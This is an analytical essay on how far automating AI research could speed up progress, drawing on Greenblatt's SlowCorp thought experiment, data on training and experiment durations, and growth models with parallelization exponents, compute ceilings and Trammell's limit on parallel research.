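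Even so, faster thinking already seems to shorten some research. OpenAI writes that its researchers commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results the next morning, and that with Ultrafast they now complete several iterations in a workday. The claim comes from a product announcement that gave no figures. An experiment that needs eight hours on the chips can't run several times in a workday, however fast the model writes, so these experiments must have been short or consisted largely of the model's own work. Either way, the research had been held up by steps that a faster model could speed up.

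### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

If nobody knows how much AI research would gain from faster thinkers, it may be easier to imagine how much the research would lose with slower ones. Greenblatt's 2025 thought experiment about slow corporations applies this idea by comparing three companies.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
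| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | median of a leading AI company | leading AI company after rapid hiring | the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp is like a leading AI company a few years from now. AutomatedCorp is the same company after AI has taken over its research. Its 200,000 AI researchers each work 50 times as fast as a human, so each does 50 years of work in one calendar year. Working day and night accounts for a factor of three, which leaves about 17 for everything else, close to the 15 that ordinary writing speed gives in the conversion above. Greenblatt asks readers to ignore that a company with 50 years could run a five-year training run. Only the researchers get more time, and an experiment takes as many calendar days as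 before.

Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of a year to match everything SlowCorp achieves in its week. So with the same compute, researchers who are much slower, fewer and less able would make algorithmic progress at least ten times more slowly. AutomatedCorp's researchers differ from NormalCorp's by similar or larger factors in the other direction, so by symmetry they should speed up algorithmic progress at least about tenfold. Greenblatt's best guess is about 20 times. Anyone who expects SlowCorp to achieve very little, but AutomatedCorp to do only slightly better than NormalCorp, has to explain why the benefit of faster, more numerous and more able researchers would level off at today's level.

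A calculation from the post's figures shows how much thought AutomatedCorp could give each experiment. Its AI researchers would use a fifth of the compute, leaving the equivalent of 8 million H100s for a calendar year. Greenblatt supposes that algorithms have improved enough to train a model about as good as GPT-4 in a week on 100 of these chips. AutomatedCorp could then do 80,000 such runs at once, or one for each researcher every two and a half weeks. In that time, the researcher would do about 2.4 years of human work.

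### Objections to the symmetry

Of the objections, Greenblatt tried hardest to build coordination into the numbers. Going down to SlowCorp divides the staff by 5, while going up to AutomatedCorp multiplies it by 50. The two steps are about equal if the parallelization exponent λ is 0.7 for the smaller companies and 0.3 for the larger, since 5^0.7 is 3.1 and 50^0.3 is 3.2. A commenter thought that a thousand AI research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and considered a speedup of 10 more likely than 20. Greenblatt replied that even with a harsh exponent of 0.4, the extra workers would be worth as much as a fivefold increase in speed, and that the AI researchers are also 50 times as fast. On this view, most of AutomatedCorp's advantage comes from its speed, which coordination problems affect much less.

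Other critics think the scarce input is experiments near the scale of the largest models. Greenblatt had argued that research keeps benefiting as the balance of inputs changes, because the field's compute grew more than ten-million-fold after AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, without becoming useless for lack of people. One commenter answered that the largest training runs grew too, so the number of experiments near that scale did not rise as much. AutomatedCorp would have no more of these experiments than NormalCorp. Greenblatt suggested that AutomatedCorp could plan a smaller final run, for instance one about a thousand times smaller, and do many experiments close to that size. By Greenblatt's estimate, this would give up a little over four years of algorithmic progress. At 20 times the normal pace, the company would make that up in less than three months.

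The commenter agreed that this might work but objected, like Forethought's interviewee, that some methods need a larger model. The commenter doubted that any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2 could have produced reasoning models. Greenblatt replied that if small-scale results never carried over, almost nothing discovered so far would matter for future models, yet companies still use Transformers. This answers the extreme version of the objection but not the milder one that some discoveries require models above a certain size. Nobody knows whether the next important discovery requires models too large for AutomatedCorp to experiment on often.

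Saturation would also break the symmetry: if today's researchers already use their compute nearly as well as anyone could, better thinking has little left to improve. Greenblatt responds by imagining aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people but have the same compute. They could worry that thinking at human speed would barely help them, and they would be wrong. Without evidence about where the limit lies, people have no more reason than the aliens to think they have reached it. This is a fair reply to anyone who merely assumes saturation, but it shows only that the limit could be far away. Greenblatt concedes that a limit must exist, since at some point researchers would have worked out the best experiments to run.

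Another commenter questioned the intuition that SlowCorp would do so badly. It looks hopeless partly because today's methods suit today's ratio of people to chips, and nobody would know what to do with 625,000 H100s per researcher. A company that had grown up with this ratio would have automated its experiments long ago and designed its training runs to finish in a day. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but by much less than a company given that ratio overnight, though the commenter could not say how much less. This seems right, and it weakens the argument considerably, because the case for a factor of 10 rests entirely on readers' sense of how badly SlowCorp would do.

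### Would a toy graph help?

Under the same post, a commenter complained that the two sides were mostly exchanging intuitions about the shape of research's dependency graph, which nobody had drawn. Some people picture research as deep and narrow, so that faster workers hardly matter. Others picture it as wide, so that a company that can pay for the compute can get around any slow step. The commenter suggested building toy models of dependency graphs to see how the ratio of width to depth affects the speedup. Greenblatt doubted that these would add much to what can be learned from how parallel AI research is now and from what economists usually find, but thought toy models of coordination among AI systems might be useful.

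The A-to-H project is such a toy model. With unlimited workers who think 50 times more slowly than humans, it takes 517 days instead of 27, or 19 times as long. With unlimited workers who think 50 times faster, it takes 17.2 days, a speedup of 1.57. These results fit the intuition that SlowCorp would be crippled but contradict the conclusion that AutomatedCorp would race ahead. The turning point that Greenblatt asks skeptics to explain arises in any fixed chain where thinking and experiments take similar amounts of time, because thinking time soon dominates the total as workers get slower and soon becomes negligible as they get faster.

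The symmetry returns if more thought removes links from the chain. Under the power law above, thinking 50 times more slowly multiplies the project's length by 50^a, and thinking 50 times faster divides it by 50^a. For speed alone to make the project 20 times faster, a must be about 0.77. AutomatedCorp also has more and better researchers, so it could reach a factor of 20 with a smaller a. If the chain kept all its links, a factor of 20 would be possible only if experiments took up no more than about 3 percent of the chain's length at human speed.

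Greenblatt is right that a graph with invented durations can't show which of these cases is closer to real research. The graph is useful for identifying what the two sides disagree about, which is how many experiments a researcher can avoid by thinking longer. The kind of experiment Greenblatt mentions, which varies researchers' labor and records how much progress they make, could settle this.

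## How long machine learning experiments take and how they can be shortened

How far faster thinking can shorten a chain depends on how long its experiments last, which ranges from minutes to months.

### From minutes to months

*LinMix* (2026), a study of how to combine different sources of training text, trained thousands of small models, then tested the best combinations on models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The smallest model had 30 million. This was all pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, a model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) and *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) report how long such runs took.

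Olmo 3, a model that the Allen Institute for AI released with its data, code and training logs, is unusually well documented. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists how long each stage took for the 32-billion-parameter version. Epoch AI has collected training times for the largest models from many developers.

| Experiment | Chips | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 30 million parameters | 1 | 12 minutes |
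| Pretraining, 100 million | 1 | 1.7 hours |
| Pretraining, 1 billion | 16 | 15 hours |
| Pretraining, 4 billion | 32 | 2 days |
| Reinforcement learning, 7 to 8 billion | 4 | 2.5 to 3 days |
| Reinforcement learning, 30 billion | 16 | 3 days |
| Olmo 3, all pretraining stages | 512 to 1,024 | 47 days |
| Olmo 3, all later training | up to 1,024 | 9 days |
| GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B, Grok 3 | 16,000 or more | 89 to 95 days |

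The small runs are easy to do in parallel. *LinMix* used 1,024 models with 100 million parameters each in one comparison. One chip would need about ten weeks to train them one after another, while 1,024 chips would need less than two hours.

The Olmo team spent the 56 days applying a recipe it had already developed on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. Some of that time still went to choosing settings. The team tried four learning rates in parallel for 36 hours, then spent about 12 hours evaluating and merging the results. Reinforcement learning took five days, including at least one lost to unstable hardware. After the release, the team continued its best run for another 21 days and got a better model, Olmo 3.1.

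Developers can partly choose how long their largest training runs take. Grok 3 used about 17 times as much computation as GPT-4 but took five fewer days to train, because its developer, xAI, had a much larger and newer cluster. But Epoch AI finds that training times for leading language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a company that started later could use better chips and algorithms. If the trend continues, the longest runs would reach that length around 2027, give or take two years.

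### Running time and queuing time

*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (Hu et al., 2024) analyzed six months of job records from 2023, taken from two clusters at Shanghai AI Laboratory with 4,704 chips in total. The median job ran for two minutes, and fewer than 5 percent of jobs lasted over a day. In one cluster, evaluations made up 93 percent of the jobs and used 0.8 percent of the chip time, while pretraining made up 3 percent of the jobs and used 94 percent of the chip time. One can therefore learn very little from a typical job about what a project spends its time waiting for.

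Evaluations were the smallest and shortest jobs, but they waited longest in the queue because the laboratory had reserved most chips for pretraining and ran evaluations at low priority on the rest. Scarce compute caused this wait, so it shouldn't count as part of the experiment's length. Measuring from job submission to result therefore overestimates how much of the time in the chain is unavoidable.

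Some of the running time was also avoidable. One test of programming ability took less than four minutes, and the chip was producing answers for only about half of that time. Loading the model and preparing the data took 30 percent, and the chip sat idle for another 19 percent while ordinary processors checked the programs. The laboratory separated these steps and balanced the work across chips, which let it finish a batch of evaluations up to 1.8 times as fast.

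These records predate reasoning models. Ettinger and colleagues report that evaluation took a larger share of computing during Olmo's later training, partly because reasoning models write long answers.

### Why more chips cannot make a run arbitrarily short

In each training step, a model processes a batch of text, and the chips compute how to change its parameters. The next step starts from the changed parameters, so it cannot begin until they are ready. Within a step, the computation passes through the model's layers in order and then in reverse.

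Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, turn this into a minimum duration. They count two matrix multiplications per layer in each direction, so four per layer. However many chips share a multiplication, starting it and exchanging the results takes about 9 microseconds. A step through 100 layers therefore takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, and

minimum duration = (tokens ÷ tokens per batch) × 4 × layers × 9 microseconds

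Current runs take far longer than this minimum. Olmo's main pretraining phase used 5.5 trillion tokens in batches of about 8 million, or about 690,000 steps. It lasted 44.5 days, or 5.6 seconds per step. The same number of steps through a 100-layer model would take at least 41 minutes. The size of the cluster kept Olmo's run from being shorter.

Larger models need more text, and so more training steps. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume 20 tokens of text per parameter, batches of 4 million tokens and a time limit of three months. Under these assumptions, no number of present-day chips could complete a training run of more than about 2 × 10^31 operations. Efficiency falls much sooner, at about 2 × 10^28 operations, because each chip's share of a multiplication becomes so small that moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic. They warn that either figure could be off by a factor of ten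 or even a hundred. For comparison, training Grok 3 took 3.5 × 10^26 operations.

In their simplified formulas, the largest possible run grows with the square of the time allowed, so the shortest time for a given run grows with the square root of its size. For a run as large as Grok 3's, that gives about 12 days at good efficiency, with seven or eight times as many chips as a 90-day run needs. The absolute minimum would be about eight and a half hours. Many companies train on more than 20 tokens per parameter, which requires more steps and raises the minimum.

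Larger batches would reduce the number of steps, but only up to a point. Each batch gives an estimate of the best direction to change the parameters, and once that estimate is accurate, adding more text to the batch hardly improves it. *Power Lines* (2025) defines a critical batch size at which a run needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum amount of text. By the usual formula, a run with batches nine times that size would take about 11 percent more steps than the minimum, but use ten times the minimum amount of text.

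The estimate of the limit depends heavily on how fast the critical batch size grows. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that it grows with the cube root of model size. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* also considers a newer measurement, in which it grows with the amount of text to the power 0.47. With that measurement, efficiency falls at about 3 × 10^30 operations rather than 2 × 10^28. Later work supports the dependence on text. *Power Lines* finds a similar pattern, and *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) finds that the number of steps needed for a given batch size depends mostly on the amount of text and hardly on model size. Under the newer measurement, a hundred times as much text requires about 11 times as many steps, so the minimum duration still rises as models grow, but more slowly than the original estimate implied.

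### Tasks that take a month

Reinforcement learning adds another sequential dependency, because the model has to write an answer before it can be scored. In the 30-billion-parameter run from *CantoneseLLM v2*, writing answers took up 87 percent of a typical step. The average answer was about 3,700 tokens long, but some reached the limit of 16,384. These long answers accounted for most of the time because each step had to wait for the last answer to finish. More chips could produce more answers at once but could not finish the longest one sooner.

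This becomes a serious problem if companies want agents that can carry out month-long projects. By the rough conversion above, an AI system at ordinary speed works 5 to 50 times as fast as a human researcher, so it would take between 14 hours and six days to do a person's month of work. A laboratory can run a thousand attempts in parallel, so one round of testing would take about as long as a single attempt.

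Training would take far longer. The *CantoneseLLM v2* run had 300 steps, and if each step had to wait for a month-long task, the run would last between six months and five years. A laboratory can avoid this by updating the model before the slowest attempts are finished, but the model then learns from attempts by an older version of itself. It can also score attempts partway through, but the scores may reward work that only looks promising. Or it can train on shorter tasks, but the model may then never learn to follow a plan for a month. If the task itself includes a two-week training run, each attempt takes at least two weeks, however fast the model writes.

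### Small models as stand-ins

The most common way to shorten an experiment is to do it on a smaller model. In *LinMix*, a run with 4 billion parameters used 1,000 times as much chip time as one with 100 million. Researchers can also train models of several sizes, fit a curve called a scaling law to the results, and extend it to a size they have not trained. OpenAI used this method to predict some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power (Eth and Davidson, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Forethought, 2025).

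But small models are poor at many of the tasks researchers care about. Ettinger and colleagues note that they often do no better than chance on mathematics and programming tests, so a good change and a bad one get the same score. For small runs, the Olmo team therefore measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, which rises before the model can produce that answer. The team also averaged related tests and removed some of the noisiest. These methods make small differences visible, but the differences may not persist in a large model.

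Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that some of the most important differences between algorithms grow with scale. An earlier estimate held that better algorithms had made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The team tested major innovations from that period in small models, and together these accounted for less than a factor of ten. Much of the rest came from the switch from recurrent networks to the Transformer, whose advantage increases with computing power. They conclude that such an innovation may look modest in small models, so a laboratory may not recognize it before committing a lot of compute.

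The earlier estimate was based on *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which judged gains of this kind negligible after fitting equations to the published results of many different models. Gundlach and colleagues instead trained the competing designs at several sizes and compared them, which gives better evidence, at least for the innovations they tested.

Suppose a new method is only 0.8 times as efficient as the old one in the smallest runs, but its relative efficiency grows by half with each tenfold increase in computing power. A team that tests only the smallest size would discard it, even though it would be four times as efficient as the old one at full scale, with 10,000 times the computing power. A team that also tests it at ten times the smallest size sees the ratio rise to 1.2 and has a reason to continue. But if noise means the growth factor per tenfold increase could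 be anywhere from 1.3 to 1.7, the new method's predicted relative efficiency at full scale could be anywhere from 2.3 to 6.7. Extrapolation can therefore find improvements that depend on scale, but it needs runs at several sizes and becomes less reliable the further it extends beyond them. It also can't identify methods that have no effect below a certain size. Forethought's interviewee suspected that training on human ratings is one of these.

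*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but offers another explanation for it. Researchers may have developed algorithms that work best at large scales because companies kept increasing their computing power. If so, researchers with a fixed amount of compute might find more improvements that work at the sizes they can test. Past progress can't show whether this is true, because compute grew throughout.

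### Stopping early and reusing models

A laboratory can also watch a run and stop it once the outcome seems clear. This shortens failed runs but not successful ones. In the version of the A-to-H project with a loop, which takes 34 days on average, each failed attempt takes seven days. If the team could recognize a failure after two days of the medium run, a failed attempt would take three days, and the average for the project would fall to 30.

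Early results can mislead, though. A model trained at a low learning rate may lead at first and fall behind later. Suppose the two-day check catches every bad version but also rejects a fifth of the good ones. The chance of success per attempt then drops from 50 to 40 percent, and the average project takes 31.5 days. Early stopping would save no time if the check rejected two fifths of the good versions.

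Another way to shorten an experiment is to start from a partly trained model. The last part of Olmo's pretraining used specially selected text on mathematics, programming and other subjects. Trying two versions of this stage took about a day and a half, since both started from the same model. Repeating the pretraining first would have added more than six weeks. But the method can test only changes that a team can make late in training, so it is little use for testing a new arrangement of layers. A source of text that helps at the end of training might also have a different effect if it were included from the start.

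Faster chips shorten a run without changing what it measures. Olmo's steps lasted more than a thousand times the minimum, so chips twice as fast could have nearly halved its pretraining time. The minimum is harder to reduce. Epoch AI reports that the delays in starting a computation and passing a message between chips have improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of performance.

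Larger clusters also break down more often. In the Shanghai records, hardware and network problems caused only 11 percent of failures, but the jobs that failed this way used over 82 percent of the chip time of all failed jobs. Most were long pretraining runs, which had to restart from their last saved state. A laboratory that doubles the number of chips to halve the length of a run will lose some of the time saved to such failures.

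### Starting the next stage early

In the project with a loop, the team could start the medium and large runs together on day 10. If the medium run succeeds, the project ends on day 20 instead of day 27. If it fails, the team abandons the large run after seven days, adjusts the method and starts both again. The average duration falls from 34 days to 27, but the team wastes an average of seven days of chip time on abandoned large runs. The overlap is worthwhile if finishing a week earlier matters more than the wasted chip time.

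Teams already do this in milder forms. Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory evaluated intermediate versions of a model and adjusted the settings during pretraining. A team can also prepare reinforcement learning on an unfinished model, but it may have to repeat the work if the finished model behaves differently.

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine shows how much time overlapping the steps of a project can save when thinking takes hardly any time. Chinese authorities shared the genome of the virus on January 11, 2020, and Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the vaccine's design on January 13. The first volunteer received a dose on March 16, and the US Food and Drug Administration authorized emergency use on December 18. Designing the vaccine instantly would have saved two of the 342 days between the genome's release and the authorization.

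Most of the rest was testing, and part of that had a minimum length. Volunteers in the final trial got two doses four weeks apart, and the main analysis counted infections only from two weeks after the second. Enrolling 30,000 volunteers instead of 3,000 made infections accumulate faster, but it could not shorten those six weeks.

Moderna saved time by starting each trial before the previous one ended. The second trial began on May 29 and the final one on July 27, while researchers were still following the first volunteers, which they planned to do for a year after the second dose. If the final trial had waited for that follow-up to end, it could not have begun before April 2021. The company also used government money to help expand production before it knew whether the vaccine worked, and would have had to throw the doses away if the trial had failed.

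### Could training time stop progress from accelerating?

If AI systems take over all of AI research, better systems will do faster research, which will produce better systems. Eth and Davidson consider whether this feedback could make software progress accelerate even with a fixed stock of chips. They discuss the objection that each new generation needs months of training. If each generation can design only a somewhat better successor, and every successor takes three months to train, progress cannot accelerate much no matter how quickly the systems think.

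Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also shorten training. Suppose a run takes two months and researchers make training 30 times as efficient. The company could use a factor of 10 to train a more capable model and the remaining factor of 3 to finish in 20 days. If every run is somewhat shorter than the last, training time delays the acceleration but does not stop it. Some improvements, such as better prompts and tools for agents, require no new training run.

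In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson (2025) guesses that, without retraining, the efficiency of AI software would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled. To halve the training time as well, a company has to use a sixth doubling for shorter training runs instead of better models, so each doubling of the pace takes about 20 percent longer. If one doubling of efficiency were enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the requirement to two, so the proportional delay is largest in the scenarios where progress would otherwise accelerate fastest.

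That calculation assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. Davidson also modeled a sudden start, in which AI takes over research while training still takes 100 days. In one example, retraining delays the point at which capabilities grow without limit from 5 months to 16. (In reality, they would reach some other limit first.) If training initially takes 30 days, retraining roughly doubles the time instead of tripling it. Davidson concludes that such an explosion in capabilities is unlikely to take less than ten months unless training runs are already much shorter when it begins, or improvements that need no retraining turn out to be large.

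The simple calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that research and training alternate, whereas researchers keep improving the software during a run. It is too optimistic if a smaller computation cannot keep the same number of chips busy, and Davidson says retraining could then cause a much longer delay. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas suggest that, on an unchanged cluster, better algorithms could cut the computation for a run like Grok 3's by a factor of more than 50, and the running time from 90 days to less than two, before efficiency fell much.

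The reply is weaker for other parts of training. More efficient algorithms do not shorten a month-long task that an agent must finish before anyone can score it. The reply also does not help if researchers can find the next improvement only in very large models, because they would then have to use their efficiency gains to train larger models rather than to finish sooner. Eth and Davidson call training time an open question and allow that every approach that avoids long runs might fail.

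## Whether more researchers meet a ceiling or only diminishing returns

Long experiments are one reason to expect that a laboratory with a million researchers would reach a fixed limit on its speed. Most growth models of AI research have no such limit. They raise the number of researchers to a power λ, the parallelization exponent, which is usually between 0 and 1. Each added researcher then speeds up progress less than the one before, but enough of them can make progress arbitrarily fast.

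The two descriptions can predict similar speedups at the team sizes anyone has observed. If λ is 0.4, 50 times as many researchers make progress 4.8 times as fast. Amdahl's law with a serial fraction of 20 percent predicts 4.6 times as fast.

| Researchers, relative to today | Speedup with λ = 0.4 | Speedup with a serial fraction of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| 50 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
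| 1,000 | 15.8 | 4.98 |
| 1,000,000 | 251 | 5.00 |

If a program would take today's staff ten years, a million times as many researchers would finish it in about two weeks under the power law and in two years under Amdahl's law.

A laboratory that knew only the effect of growing fiftyfold could not tell whether Amdahl's law or a power law applied. Measurements at smaller sizes would help, since the speedups the two laws predict differ by about 40 percent at ten times the researchers. But when AI companies hired more people, they also bought more chips and adopted better methods, so the effect of hiring alone is hard to isolate. Progress might also follow the power law exactly up to some team size and then stop speeding up, in which case no measurement below that size would reveal the limit.

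One sign of a serial chain would be an exponent that falls as the team grows. The exponent at a given team size is the percentage by which progress speeds up when the number of researchers rises by 1 percent. Under Amdahl's law, it equals the share of the current duration that more researchers can still shorten. With a serial fraction of 20 percent, the exponent is 0.8 at the start, 0.5 with four times as many researchers and 0.07 with fifty times as many. Greenblatt's guesses also fall with size, from 0.7 for smaller companies to 0.3 for larger ones, but they are not measurements.

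### Where the exponent comes from

The economist Charles Jones introduced the exponent in a 1995 model of economic growth. The philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives its central equation:

rate of progress = δ · L^λ · A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work and have to coordinate. β is positive because ideas get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. In models of AI progress, A often stands for the efficiency of AI software.

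If the number of researchers, L, is constant, the time needed to reach a given level of technology is proportional to 1/L^λ. Multiplying the number of researchers by n therefore divides that time by n^λ, which is a speedup in Amdahl's sense.

We can infer little about λ by itself from past growth. Dividing the equation by A gives technology's growth rate, δ·L^λ·A^(−β). If this rate stays constant while the number of researchers grows, the extra researchers must exactly offset the increasing difficulty, so λ/β must equal the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of L.

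If the number of researchers grows by 20 percent a year and software efficiency by 40 percent, λ must be twice β. A λ of 0.6 with a β of 0.3 and a λ of 0.3 with a β of 0.15 both fit these growth rates. But for a sudden millionfold increase in researchers, a λ of 0.6 gives a speedup of about 4,000-fold, while a λ of 0.3 gives about 63-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise can identify λ only in combination with other parameters.

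The values used for λ are therefore mostly judgments. Davidson and Houlden set it at 0.6 in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), and say they know of no good evidence for any particular value. Greenblatt called 0.4 harsh. According to Tadepalli, the AI Futures Model, from the group behind *AI 2027*, also follows the style of Jones's model.

### Combining researchers with compute

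Researchers need compute for their experiments, so many growth models combine the two. The simplest way is the Cobb–Douglas form:

research effort = L^α · C^(1 − α)

C is experiment compute, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of labor. Davidson and Houlden use an α of 0.5, so a million times as much labor with fixed compute gives a thousand times the research effort. Raising that thousand to the power λ, with λ = 0.6, gives a speedup of 63.

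This form has no ceiling either, and it implies that enough researchers can make up for any shortage of chips. With α at 0.5, a laboratory that lost 99 percent of its chips could restore its research effort by employing 100 times as many researchers. That is hard to believe in a field where researchers learn mainly by training models.

Davidson and Houlden apply λ to added copies but not to faster thinking when they estimate the first effect of automation. They use Forethought's scenario, in which there are 30 copies of each researcher and each copy thinks 30 times as fast as a human. The copies multiply the pace of software progress by 30^(0.5 × 0.6), or 2.8, and the faster thinking multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5, for a combined factor of 15. By the same formula, 900 copies of each researcher at human speed would multiply the pace by 7.7, while the original number of researchers thinking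 900 times as fast would multiply it by 30.

Their simulation of what happens next drops this distinction. It counts every software improvement, including faster thinking, as an equivalent increase in the number of copies. Better software then supplies more AI labor, which improves the software further. Each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, where p is λα and r is λα/β. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, and a higher p makes the acceleration sharper. If r is 2, for example, each doubling takes 90 percent as long as the last when p is 0.3, and 81 percent as long when p is 0.6.

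Davidson and Houlden's model limits how good software can become but sets no minimum time for a doubling. With their median initial speedup, the first doubling takes about 11 days, much less time than Olmo 3's pretraining took. In one variant of the model, training time halves whenever the pace of progress doubles, so it has no minimum either.

### When scarce compute sets a ceiling

The constant-elasticity form allows for inputs that cannot replace each other so easily:

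research effort = [α·L^ρ + (1 − α)·C^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks toward zero as the program adds researchers. This leaves only the compute term, so research effort can never exceed C·(1 − α)^(1/ρ). If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling.

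The next table shows research effort relative to today's, with fixed compute and α at 0.5.

| σ | 1,000 times the researchers | 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 8.3 | 14.1 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 16.6 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 31.6 | 1,000 | none |

A small difference in σ matters a great deal for large increases in staff, though hardly at all for modest ones, and economists have trouble measuring σ that precisely. In a comment on his own earlier estimates, Parker Whitfill, a researcher at METR, concluded that one was wrong because it ignored improvements in algorithms and so understated how quickly compute was getting cheaper.

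At a σ of 0.5, multiplying the number of researchers by n multiplies research effort by 1/((1 − α) + α/n). This is Amdahl's formula, with 1 − α as the serial fraction. A laboratory short of chips could therefore show exactly the same gains from adding researchers as one whose tasks have to wait for one another.

In the constant-elasticity form, doubling the number of chips doubles the ceiling. But if dependence between tasks sets the limit, extra chips help only when the laboratory can use them to shorten a run or to start later tasks on a guess about earlier results.

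Suppose the team in the A-to-H project has enough chips for only five small runs at a time. The twenty runs then take four days instead of one, and the project takes 30 days even with unlimited researchers. With enough chips to do all twenty runs at once, the project takes 27 days, which is the span. Adding chips to do more small runs at once would not shorten the project further.

Faster thinking also affects the two models differently. In the constant-elasticity form, it only adds to L, so it meets the same ceiling as extra copies. In the A-to-H project, researchers who think ten times as fast cut the span from 27 days to 18, which no number of copies could do. To find out which kind of ceiling it faces, a laboratory would have to vary its chips, number of researchers and thinking speed separately.

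### Trammell's limit on parallel research

Trammell objects that even a power law with a small λ overstates the gains from adding researchers. A factory that doubles all its inputs can double its output by doing the same things twice. Doubling research inputs doesn't guarantee twice the output, because duplicated discoveries are worth little.

Trammell's robot factory shows how far the power law can go wrong. Suppose its present engineers would need a year to double its productivity. Ten minutes is about 1/52,560 of a year, so under the power law with a λ of 0.4, 630 billion times as many engineers could double it in ten minutes. No number of engineers could actually do this, because they would still have to wait for the results of their tests.

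Trammell therefore adds another input, "parallelization technology", which covers whatever allows people or AI systems to divide, carry out, coordinate and integrate research. An accurate simulator of the production line is one example. Another is Anthropic's agent teams, which let more AI agents work usefully on one project. If P is the amount of research input that this technology can put to use, then

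effective research input = the lesser of L and P

This is stricter than a constant-elasticity form with some substitution, because extra researchers add nothing once L exceeds P. But any form with σ below 1 also has a ceiling, so the argument doesn't depend on the sharp cutoff.

Trammell thinks P has usually grown fast enough that a lack of researchers was the more important limit. If so, historical data come mostly from conditions in which the ceiling did not matter, so they can't show where it is. Automation could change this by making L grow far faster than before.

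Trammell adds that an AI laboratory can't avoid the ceiling by trying every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters were a single bit, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models. With today's technology, storing them would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

### Three cases for an intelligence explosion

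The usual argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating as AI improves itself, compares how fast software has improved with how fast research inputs have grown. If software has improved faster, the returns to research seem strong enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Once better software means more AI researchers, progress should accelerate. Eth and Davidson of Forethought make a version of this argument.

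Trammell accepts half of this. If software has improved more slowly than research inputs have grown, fixed inputs will not produce an explosion in the new model either. But if it has improved faster, the outcome also depends on how quickly P grows:

1. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as effective research inputs, the usual conclusion holds.
2. If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens, but more slowly.
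3. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

A simplified version in Jones's notation, leaving out experiment compute, shows why. Suppose the stock of chips is fixed, so that the number of AI researchers it can run, L, grows in proportion to software efficiency, A. Let P grow as A^π. If the lesser of L and P replaces L in Jones's equation, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λπ − β) when P is scarcer, and to A^(λ − β) otherwise.

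This example assumes that λ is 0.6, β is 0.3, L starts equal to P, and software starts out growing at 100 percent a year. If π is 1 or more, parallelization never holds the researchers back, and A reaches infinity in 3.3 years. (The equations would stop describing reality long before then.) If π is 0.75, A reaches infinity in 6.7 years. If π is 0.5, growth stays exponential at the starting rate. If π is 0, so that P is fixed, the ceiling prevents an explosion, and growth slows as ideas get harder to find, even though the number of AI researchers keeps rising.

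### Exceptions and replies

Trammell allows that automation could do more than add researchers. Each AI researcher could also become more intelligent, or develop better taste in research, much faster than people can. AI systems will presumably not leave a laboratory to found competitors, and some growth models suggest that their staying would help technological progress enormously.

For now, copies of one AI model tend to share the same biases. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, but expects that developers will eventually be able to build AI teams that think in more varied ways than human teams do.

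Greater intelligence is the most important of these exceptions, because a better researcher can shorten the chain by choosing experiments that make others unnecessary. Counting researchers doesn't capture this effect. Tadepalli raises a related objection to Jones's model, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If most of the gain from automation comes from better researchers, a ceiling on how many are useful may matter little.

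The ceiling might also be very high. Trammell expects that replacing human researchers with AI could bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. Davidson and Houlden suggest that copies of an AI might share their internal activations instead of communicating in language, and guess that better coordination could make learning 3 to 10 times as efficient. Such changes would make researchers easier to coordinate but would not shorten an experiment.

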